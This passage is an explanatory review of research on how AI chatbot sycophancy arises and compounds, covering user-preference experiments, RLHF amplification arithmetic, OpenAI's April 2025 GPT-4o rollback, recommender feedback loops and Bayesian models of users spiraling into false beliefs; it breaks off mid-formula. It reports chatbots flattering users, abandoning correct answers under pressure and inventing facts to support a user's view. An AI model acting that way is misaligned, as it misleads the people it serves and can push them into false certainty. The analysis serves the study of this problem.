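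Users could also strengthen the loop by asking AI for advice mainly when it would push them further toward their first leaning. An experiment that assigned chats at random would then understate the harm. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather use one of their chats now or save it for a later task. The AI moved people away from their first leaning at least as much when they wanted to use a chat as when they wanted to save it.

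People wanted help more often with complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less often with moral ones. They also wanted it for tasks where they later found the chat more useful and enjoyable. Participants were asked only which of the experiment's tasks they wanted to discuss with an AI, so their answers can't show whether someone would pick a chatbot over a friend because the chatbot is more likely to agree. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than those who used it less. This is some evidence that heavy users aren't especially easy to flatter, although they may differ from other people in many ways.

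### Are models already as agreeable as users like?

These results could fit together if current models are already close to the level of sycophancy users like best. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this may be the case, and call that level the users' "bliss point", a term from economics. This would explain why Naveed and Fain's participants penalized a more independent version but did not reward more sycophantic ones.

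If users like an intermediate level of sycophancy best, approval would push models toward that level. Near it, a slightly more sycophantic model would gain almost no approval, so the loop gain would be close to zero. A company that moved far from that level in either direction would lose approval and have a reason to move back, so sycophancy would stop growing but would also be hard to remove.

The models on the market fit this account. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version in the experiment. Models had become only slightly more sycophantic since 2024, and that trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would need about ten years at that rate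 to match the more sycophantic version.

The trend may be flat because users don't want more sycophancy, or because companies are limiting it even though users do. The test also covered only each model's first reply to a short, neutrally worded message about an experimental task, and it included no models released since May 2026. Models could keep scoring the same on this test while becoming more agreeable about people's relationships or over long conversations.

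In Naveed and Fain's study, the default version averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for a more sycophantic version to score higher. The apparent limit to users' appetite for sycophancy may therefore be partly due to the scale's upper limit. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem, with average ratings around 3.5, but they tested no version less sycophantic than the baseline. Their participants might have liked a more independent version even better.

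The experiments in which users preferred sycophancy don't rule out a bliss point either, meaning a level of agreement past which approval falls. Cheng and colleagues compared supportive responses with condemning ones, and the 500 people who tried three systems compared a sycophantic one with a neutral one and a challenging one. Ordinary models are already sycophantic, so a preference for sycophancy over less agreeable alternatives doesn't show that users want more agreement than they now get.

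The bliss point is therefore a reasonable interpretation for short conversations about practical decisions and policy, where two experiments found that users did not reward an ordinary model for added sycophancy. It is much less certain for personal conflicts, because neither experiment covered them and Cheng and colleagues did not include an ordinary model. Users may want more agreement about personal conflicts than about practical decisions. The bliss point is also an average, so a person who likes much more agreement than most would still reward a model for providing it.

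## How user approval returns to the model

Users' preference for agreement changes a model only if its developer acts on it. The loop's fifth premise is that developers do, and that later versions become more sycophantic as a result. A developer can train a model directly on user ratings, or test candidate versions on a small group of users and release the one they prefer.

### From ratings to behavior

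In preference training, a model first writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of replies raters tend to pick. The developer then adjusts the original model to write higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

The standard formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that raters pick reply A over reply B to the difference between their rewards:

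P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

Suppose two replies are equally good, but one agrees with the user and raters pick it 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when a developer optimizes a model against such a reward. They measure the distance from the starting model by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best trade-off between reward and distance has a simple form:

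new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / penalty weight).

Dividing the gap of 0.20 by a penalty weight of 0.1 gives an exponent of 2.0, which multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by about 7.4. A model that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. The table shows the result for other penalty weights and starting points.

| Penalty weight | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
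|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

At a penalty weight of 1, a model that starts out evenly split learns to agree exactly as often as raters prefer the agreeing reply. At lower weights it agrees much more often than that, so even raters who are almost indifferent can produce a model that nearly always agrees. A model that strongly favors its own answer at the start (right-hand column) is harder to shift because it rarely writes the agreeing reply, so training has little to amplify.

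The example assumes that the two replies are equally good, which they usually aren't when the user is wrong. Suppose raters also pick a true reply over a false one 60% of the time when nothing else differs. This corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and suppose it adds to the reward for agreement. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that was evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing before training would then agree with mistaken users only 11% of the time and with correct users almost always. If raters couldn't tell true from false, it would agree with both groups 88% of the time. The same training can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether raters recognize the right answer.

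The strength of raters' preferences also matters. If they favor an agreeing reply 55% of the time over nine different corrections but only 5% of the time over a tenth, excellent one, the average reward gap favors correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices and optimization is weak, the sign of this average determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under strong optimization, a few replies with very high rewards can reverse that change.

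These results assume unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, so the 88% illustrates the mechanism and isn't a prediction for any real model. To see how often real rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that endorsed the error had the higher average score.

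They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same reward can therefore reduce sycophancy on some questions and still increase it overall. Across all the questions, a version of the model with full preference training endorsed users' errors more often than the version without it.

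### What raters reward

Much of the suspicion that human ratings cause sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They labeled features of the replies in a human preference dataset released by Anthropic, then used a statistical model to predict which reply people had picked, with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be picked, but people also favored truthful replies.

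*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined those data along with two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between collections. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This considerably weakens the case against human raters, because rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right doesn't teach it to agree with users who are wrong.

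Ratings from a chatbot's own users may be more biased than these collections suggest. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because someone with a misconception will favor a reply that repeats it. If they are right, a user's thumbs-up is less reliable than a rating from a stranger with no stake in the question.

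### Sycophancy before preference training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a vast body of text, then fine-tune it to imitate example replies. Preference training comes after both stages, so any sycophancy the model shows before then can't come from its own preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers publish a version from each training stage. The table gives their sycophancy scores after fine-tuning and after preference training.

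| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

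*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with one of the same models. OLMo 3 7B switched away from correct answers 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Blank and colleagues challenged the model once, with objections such as "Are you sure?", while Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. Under that heavier pressure, the fine-tuned model already switched about 60% of the time, which may have hidden some of the effect of the next training stage.

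*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that studies of where sycophancy comes from can also disagree because they measure different behaviors. The paper covers 13 versions of models from five families. When a question came with someone's suggested answer, every base model moved toward it, and moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But when a user objected to a model's earlier answer without giving a reason, base models mostly kept that answer. Every version trained beyond the base stage gave up its answer more often, including those that had only imitated example replies.

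Even where preference training increases sycophancy, user approval may not be the cause. The developers of OLMo 3 built about half of its preference data without anyone rating replies. They assumed that a larger model would write better replies, so they had Qwen3-32B write all the preferred ones and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B write all the rejected ones. The larger model's replies were better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. A model trained on these pairs alone abandoned correct answers 35% of the time when challenged. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies, the figure fell to 0.6%.

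The pairs do not appear to reward sycophancy. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also reports almost no sycophantic signal in OLMo 3's preference data. Blank and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general difference between the two writers, spread thinly across the data, which included a habit that hardly any single pair shows.

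A rise in sycophancy after preference training is therefore weak evidence for the fifth premise unless the preferences came from users. But Yang and colleagues note that developers of open models often fine-tune them on replies from leading commercial models, which had their own preference training. So users of one company's chatbot could contribute indirectly to sycophancy in another's.

### The GPT-4o update

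The best evidence that users' approval can make a commercial model more sycophantic is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI described what happened in two posts, the longer of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

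An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If the main signal lowers the reward for unearned agreement by 0.10 and the penalty weight is 0.1, a model that started out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 27% of the time. If the main signal and user ratings that favor agreement by 0.20 each get half the weight, the combined reward favors agreement by 0.05, and the same model ends up agreeing 62% of the time. A company can therefore make a model much more sycophantic without anyone deciding to reward flattery.

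OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The results of its automated behavior tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

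OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

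The episode supports the fifth premise, but OpenAI's account does not establish how large the effect was. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI has not published results for the same update without the ratings.

The episode is weaker evidence for a feedback loop that keeps growing. The user approval that favored releasing the model came from short trials, and within days of the full release, early usage and feedback helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. The same change spread gradually over a year of updates might not have prompted a correction.

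OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials went well. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was revising its methods to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Anthropic now reports on sycophancy in its models' system cards.

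Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a company sees at once whether a user liked a reply but rarely learns whether the advice worked out. The user may not regret a decision until months later, and may never mention it to the chatbot. Usage-based pricing and user-retention targets also reward companies for pleasing users in the short term.

### Whether the effect compounds

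A steady preference for agreement can make a model more sycophantic without creating a loop. In the 55% example, raters' preference never changes. If the company trains each new version from the same starting model, with the same penalty, every version will agree 88% of the time. One version's sycophancy has no effect on the next version's, so the loop gain is zero.

The result is different if each version becomes the starting point for the next. A model that began at 50% would reach 88% after one round and 98% after two, because each round multiplies the odds by 7.4 again. If *p* is the chance of agreeing now, the chance after the next round is

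7.4*p* / (1 + 6.4*p*),

and the gain is the slope of this curve. At 10%, one extra point of agreement in this round adds about 2.8 points in the next. At 50% it adds 0.4, because the rate is running out of room to rise. The gain is above 1 only while the model agrees less than about 27% of the time, though the rate keeps rising afterwards because every round adds a new push.

OpenAI's description suggests something between the two cases. For each update, the company starts from a base model, fine-tunes it on replies written by people or by existing models, and then applies the reward signals. Restarting from a base model removes habits that earlier training on ratings produced, but replies from existing models can bring them back. OpenAI doesn't say what share of these replies comes from its own earlier chatbots, and the gain depends heavily on that share.

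This loop is also slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the rollback. The 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared have not become clearly more sycophantic since 2024, as they should have if the effect had been compounding strongly across the industry.

Very sycophantic models may be hard to fix with ratings alone, because raters can reward a reply that corrects the user only if the model writes one. If a model agrees with the user half the time, half of all pairs of replies contain one that agrees and one that doesn't. That share falls to 21% if the model agrees 88% of the time, and to about 4% if it agrees 98% of the time. Even raters who had come to dislike flattery would then have few chances to choose a reply that disagrees over one that agrees.

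### Clicks that retrain a recommender

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or news items that people see, have had this problem for longer. They learn from clicks, but people can click only on what the system shows them.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what the system's output changes. The last column of the table adds a possible counterpart for chatbots.

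| Loop | What the output changes | Example | Chatbot counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it | Users who dislike flattery leave |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Agreement makes a user surer |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | Recommendations affect how long someone watches each kind of video | Stored notes record a belief the chatbot encouraged |
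| Model | The data for retraining | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to | Users rate only the replies the model wrote |
| Outcome | The event the system is predicting | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | A user told that a friend is hostile acts coldly, and the friend becomes hostile |

The slow loop is mainly a model loop, but the other kinds of loop can strengthen it. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. If people who dislike flattery left a chatbot in the same way, more and more of its ratings would come from people who enjoy flattery, even if nobody's taste had changed.

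Another of their simulations produces runaway preferences. Each user has an interest in some topic between 0 and 1, and the system recommends the topic to anyone it predicts to be more than 50% likely to click. Each round moves the user's interest part of the way toward what the system did:

new interest = (1 − *a*) × old interest + *a* × *d*,

where *d* is 1 if the system recommended the topic and 0 if it didn't, and *a* is how easily the user is influenced. Suppose the system knows everyone's interest exactly and *a* is 0.1. After ten rounds, a user who started at 0.51 is at 0.83 and one who started at 0.49 is at 0.17. Two people who were almost identical end up far apart.

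The sharp cutoff causes the split. If the system recommended the topic with a probability equal to the user's interest, the expected value of *d* would equal the old interest, and the average interest would not change. By analogy, a chatbot that always supported whichever side a user slightly favored would polarize users more than one that supported each side in proportion to the user's belief in it.

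Some feedback loops reduce errors. In a third simulation, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, and feedback from its recommendations gradually removed the error.

Recommendations can also make people more alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 simulations by Chaney and colleagues in which feedback between a recommender and its users made the users' choices more similar and less useful to them. If most people move toward the same popular items, individuals can become more extreme while the population becomes more uniform.

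Field evidence for these effects is mixed. Qiu and colleagues list randomized experiments and observational studies in which recommenders narrowed what people saw or believed, and others that found little such effect. Systematic reviews have not settled the question. Evidence on remedies is also limited. For *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for these loops in live use or through repeated retraining.

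People can also correct a bad start. In the Music Lab experiment, participants could see how often others had downloaded each of 48 unknown songs, and songs that happened to lead early became hits. But a later reanalysis found that popularity moved closer to the songs' real appeal as downloads accumulated.

Hashemi and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with 13 language models, each simulating thousands of listeners. When the models saw how often others had recommended each song, their choices moved away from their independent judgments about four to nine times as far as people's had, and the models were less able to recover. More capable models did better, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the songs were ranked by popularity. This matters for the slow loop because AI models now do some of the rating. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred responses for the other main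 part of OLMo 3's preference data.

### What carries over to chatbots

The main problem that carries over from recommenders to chatbots is missing data. A recommender has no data on whether someone would have enjoyed an item it never showed them. Similarly, a chatbot's developer doesn't learn how users would have rated an objection the model never made.

A recommender can select only from existing items, so it can't offer a good article defending a strange belief if nobody has written one. A chatbot can write that article on request and tailor it to the user's situation. It can also write the best objection to the user's own plan, which a recommender would be unlikely to find.

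Recommenders also tailor their choices to each person, so a user's clicks quickly change that user's feed. Chatbot developers, as Qiu and colleagues point out, mostly train one model on everyone's preferences together. A single user's ratings therefore barely change the model. Memory features are reducing this difference by storing notes that let a chatbot adapt to one person without retraining.

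A thumbs-up on advice is harder to interpret than a click, which is a poor measure of quality but usually shows interest in the item. The user may have approved because the advice was right, because it was kind or because it agreed with them. The developer can't tell these reasons apart without knowing the right answer.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis extends the slow loop from one user to a population. They propose that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again, until a false belief becomes almost impossible to dislodge. In their mathematical model, described in the first section, this happens when the gain exceeds 1.

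How easily that happens depends on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. In a large group, even weak mutual trust between the AI and its users is enough, because the AI adds up everyone's certainty as if their beliefs were independent. If the AI instead averaged its users' beliefs and claimed no more certainty than a typical user, it would give each of 100 users a weight of 0.01. The gain would then equal the weight users give the AI, however many users there were, and would exceed 1 only if they trusted the AI more than themselves.

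Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the same model played an "authority" that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. Over repeated rounds they converged near one extreme or the other on every topic. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult the authority, specified how much to trust it, and given them no new outside evidence, so convergence was likely from the start.

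The researchers looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

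Variety in these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Still, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that could be examined. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety also pointed to a loss after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

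The version changes are the most interesting evidence, because most other influences on what people write about don't shift suddenly on the same dates. Qiu and colleagues still call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version may attract more of certain tasks because it is better at them. WildChat users reached the models through a separate website, so OpenAI may never have trained on their messages. The argument therefore depends on these users resembling ChatGPT users in general.

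More fundamentally, the measure records what people wrote about rather than what they believed. Two users who argue opposite sides of abortion mention much the same concepts, and a user who moves from politics to cooking mentions different concepts without losing any political beliefs.

Even a clear finding of lock-in would not be evidence of sycophancy. In the lock-in model, the AI gives everyone the same answers, and users converge. A sycophantic AI agrees with what each user already thinks, which should keep users' views apart or push them further apart. The two can occur together, for example when most users share a misconception, but we would expect an AI that influences its users to reduce variety across a population whether or not it flatters them.

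## When a conversation runs away: formal models

The fast loop needs only a user and a chatbot exchanging messages, without the ratings and retraining that the slow loop depends on. Many conversations presumably settle down after some mutual agreement, while a few end with the user certain of something false. Formal models can help explain the difference because researchers can change one factor at a time and rerun the same simulated conversation thousands of times.

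### Rational people who move apart

Researchers had shown with formal models, before today's chatbots, that people can become more extreme without reasoning badly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. After seeing the same high cholesterol result, each becomes surer of their own diagnosis. This can be rational if the meaning of the result depends on something else the doctors disagree about, such as the patient's blood sugar.

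Suppose, with invented numbers, that high cholesterol occurs in 90% of patients who have either disease 1 and low blood sugar or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and in 10% of all other patients. One doctor is 60% sure that a patient has disease 1 and 80% sure that the patient's blood sugar is low. A test then shows high cholesterol. Given the doctor's beliefs about blood sugar, this result is 74% likely under disease 1 and 26% likely under disease 2, so the doctor's confidence in disease 1 rises to 81%. A colleague who started out 60% sure of disease 2 and 80% sure of high blood sugar becomes 81% sure of disease 2 after seeing the same result. If cholesterol depended only on the disease, the result would move both doctors toward the same diagnosis.

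Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of their original view. That could be rational if participants assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most experts disagreed with them. Participants could then attribute an unwelcome study to the researchers' bias, but would find it harder to explain away a welcome one. Similarly, the value of a supporting fact from a chatbot depends on how the chatbot selected it.

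*Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2018) simulates agents whose confidence and agreement reinforce each other. The agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. At each step, an agent looks for others whose estimates are close to its own, learns from them and becomes more confident. As its confidence grows, it accepts a narrower range of views and so encounters less disagreement.

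The agents were honest and calculated correctly, but they ignored anyone whose view was too far from their own, and much of the result depends on that rule. Most agents moved toward the truth, but some became highly confident in wrong estimates. Larger networks left more agents in error because even those with extreme views could find others with similar views. In small networks, the agents that tolerated the least disagreement often had too few like-minded partners, which limited their confidence. A sycophantic chatbot would give these agents the like-minded partner they lacked.

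Standard Bayesian assumptions limit what rational reasoning can explain. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* (2023), they rule out polarization that people can predict. Someone who expects, on average, to be surer tomorrow should already be surer today. If a chatbot reliably pushes users in a direction an informed observer could foresee, either the users are wrong about something or the standard assumptions fail. In the best-known model of chatbot spirals, the users are wrong about the chatbot.

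### One round of conversation

That model comes from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, which Kartik Chandra and colleagues released in February 2026. A user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulated world, they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two views, choosing each with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
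2. The bot privately draws two facts about the question. Each has a 60% chance of favoring the truth and a 40% chance of favoring the falsehood.
3. The bot picks one message to send.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose the user mentions doubts about the flu shot, and the bot has two facts that day: a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot that can invent facts sends whatever best supports the doubt, so it might mention the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link. A sycophantic bot limited to true facts would mention the allergic reaction. If both facts had been reassuring, it would have had to send one of them.

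The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the bot chooses its message to please the user in a given round. Otherwise, it chooses impartially. The rate works much like the copying rate in the running example. When the bot tries to please, it supports whichever view the user has just voiced, so the setup doesn't favor the falsehood.

The user starts at 50% confidence, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. They chose these values arbitrarily, but report that other choices change how often spirals occur without changing the overall pattern.

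They also compared two kinds of user. The naive user treats every message as an impartial report. The informed user knows how a sycophantic bot works but not how often it is sycophantic (π), and estimates that frequency during the conversation. The table shows where spirals were more common than with an impartial bot.

| | Bot that can invent facts | Bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | From π = 0.1 upward, reaching half of conversations at π = 1 | From π = 0.1 upward, but less often than with invention |
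| Informed user | From π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from about 0.6 | From π = 0.2 upward |

Chandra and colleagues simulated two remedies, limiting the bot to true facts and warning the user. Each helped, but even together they did not eliminate spirals. They also tested a bot that invented facts at random instead of to please the user. Naive users spiraled less often with this bot than with the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. Some of the damage therefore comes from the feedback between the user's statements and the bot's replies, not just from the false facts.

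### The tipping point

The published parameters are simple enough to show by hand why some conversations run away. The following calculation does not appear in the paper.

A fact that favors the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely (0.6/0.4) if the falsehood is true, so each message multiplies or divides a naive user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A user who starts at 50% reaches 99% when those odds reach 99 to 1. A surplus of eleven messages for the falsehood gives about 86 to 1 and a surplus of twelve gives about 130 to 1, so a spiral requires twelve more messages for the falsehood than for the truth.

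Let *q* be the user's belief in the falsehood. With probability π, a bot that can invent facts supports whatever the user voiced, which is the falsehood with probability *q*. Otherwise it reports a random true fact, which favors the falsehood 40% of the time. So

chance that a message favors the falsehood = π*q* + 0.4 × (1 − π).

The odds drift toward error when this chance is above one half, which happens when

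*q* > 0.4 + 0.1/π.

That is the tipping point. A user below it tends to drift back toward the truth, and a user above it tends to become surer of the falsehood. If π is below 1/6, the tipping point is above 100%, so no user can reach it.

The bot that reports only true facts has less power. When the user voices the falsehood, this bot can support it if at least one of the two facts favors it, which happens 64% of the time. When the user voices the truth, the bot sends a fact favoring the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 16% of the time. The tipping point becomes about 0.5 + 0.21/π, which cannot be reached when π is below about 0.42.

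The table gives both tipping points and a naive user's chance of reaching 99% belief in the falsehood if the conversation has no time limit.

| π | Tipping point, inventing bot | Chance of reaching 99% | Tipping point, truthful bot | Chance of reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.8% | None | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | None | 3.3% | None | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 17% | None | 3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
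| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

The simulations stop after 100 rounds, so they should produce somewhat lower figures at low and middling rates.

With an inventing bot at π = 0.5, the user starts with 50% confidence in the falsehood, below the tipping point of 60%. One message supporting the falsehood raises their confidence to exactly 60%, and a second raises it to 69%, where the odds drift toward error. The first few messages therefore strongly influence how the conversation ends. The same feedback can also lead a user to the truth, since one who happens to lean toward it early on hears more and more support for it.

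Spirals become more common even without a tipping point, because the messages are random. An impartial bot's facts favor the falsehood 40% of the time, so an unlucky run occasionally raises a user's belief in it to 99%. At π = 0.1, the bot's messages still move every user toward the truth on average, but less strongly as the user's belief in the falsehood grows. The share of messages favoring the falsehood rises from 41% at 50% belief to almost 46% at 99% belief. Unlucky runs therefore last longer and raise belief further, which quadruples the chance of a spiral.

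The calculation also explains why a bot that invents facts at random has less effect than a sycophantic one. Its messages favor the falsehood with probability 0.4 + 0.1π, which never exceeds one half and doesn't depend on what the user believes. At π = 1, when its messages are pure noise, about 23% of naive users should still reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with half when the bot is sycophantic.

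*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports a milder result than Chandra and colleagues do, with no change in the average belief. This is because its bot draws ordinary examples of the user's hypothesis, while theirs picks the most flattering message it can.

### Where ordinary chatbots fall

Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that puts π at 50% to 70% for leading models. At those rates, with an inventing bot, the tipping point would be between 54% and 60%, so a slight leaning would be enough to start the drift. But a rate measured on one kind of test may not hold in ordinary use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that the same company's models behaved very differently in the chat interface than through the automated access that researchers normally use. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o.

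The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann provides another rough estimate. Their baseline was about as sycophantic as the average model on the market, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. If supporting and opposing considerations would otherwise be equally common, an inventing bot would produce that share at a π of 0.24, and a truthful one at a π of 0.5. At these values, the tipping points are 82% and 92%, respectively.

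On this estimate, ordinary chatbots are sycophantic enough to have a tipping point, but they push people toward error only when those people are already quite sure. The conversion is crude because a real reply can contain considerations on both sides, while the simulated bot sends a single fact. Still, the estimate suggests why short chats about everyday decisions could draw most people back toward the middle, as they did in that experiment, while a conversation with someone already convinced went the other way.

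### Why the informed user is fooled most in the middle

An informed user discounts agreement, and the right discount depends on π. If they know π exactly, agreement from an inventing bot should multiply their odds by 1.14 instead of 1.5 at π = 0.5, and by only 1.05 at π = 0.8. At the higher rate, even 100 rounds of unbroken agreement would not quite get them to 99%. Disagreement should still count for the full 1.5, for the same reason as with the copying model in the running example.

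In the simulation, spirals are most common at intermediate values of π, the bot's rate of sycophancy, which the user has to infer from the conversation. When π is high, the bot agrees so consistently that the user soon notices, stops learning from it, and ends up near 50% confidence, uncertain but not deluded. When π is low, most messages are honest. At intermediate values, the bot is honest often enough for the user to trust it somewhat, but sycophantic often enough that an unlucky user may mistake a run of flattery for evidence.

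Runaway conversations are still rare among informed users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the paper's charts for these users go up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. An informed user understands how the messages arise, so a conversation can take them from 50% to 99% sure of a belief only if it is at least 99 times as likely to occur when the belief is true as when it is false. The probabilities of all such conversations add up to at most 1 if the belief is true, so they add up to at most 1/99 if it is false.

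The informed user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, so the limit of about 1% applies to the average over all values, and the rate at a single value can be higher. Sycophancy makes these spirals more common than they are with an impartial bot. But anyone who becomes 99% sure on imperfect evidence will sometimes be wrong, and on average the informed user is wrong no more often than that confidence implies. The paper's title is therefore easy to misread, because the users who spiral in large numbers are ideal only in how they update their beliefs, and they start with a false belief about the bot.

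Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge who knows how a prosecutor selects evidence. The prosecutor can still increase the number of convictions, a result from economics known as Bayesian persuasion. Real people may do worse than this judge. In two well-known cases, users came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and kept spiraling anyway.

Surprisingly, informed users spiraled more often with the truthful sycophant than with the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces for the user to detect. Another possible explanation is that the truthful bot gives the informed user more evidence. At π = 1, agreement from an inventing bot gives the user no evidence. Agreement from a truthful one should still multiply the user's odds by 1.31, because the bot needed at least one real fact to support them. When it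 disagrees, both facts must have gone against the user, so it should divide their odds by 2.25. A user who knows this can become very sure, usually of the truth but occasionally of the falsehood, which may explain some of the extra spirals.

### Models with two stable beliefs

Chandra and colleagues' user never forgets anything and has no tendency to return to an earlier view. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add such a tendency and borrow their mathematics from physics. They describe the user's belief by *H*, the logarithm of the odds on the false view, so *H* is 0 when the user is evenly split. In the simplest case, *H* changes at the rate

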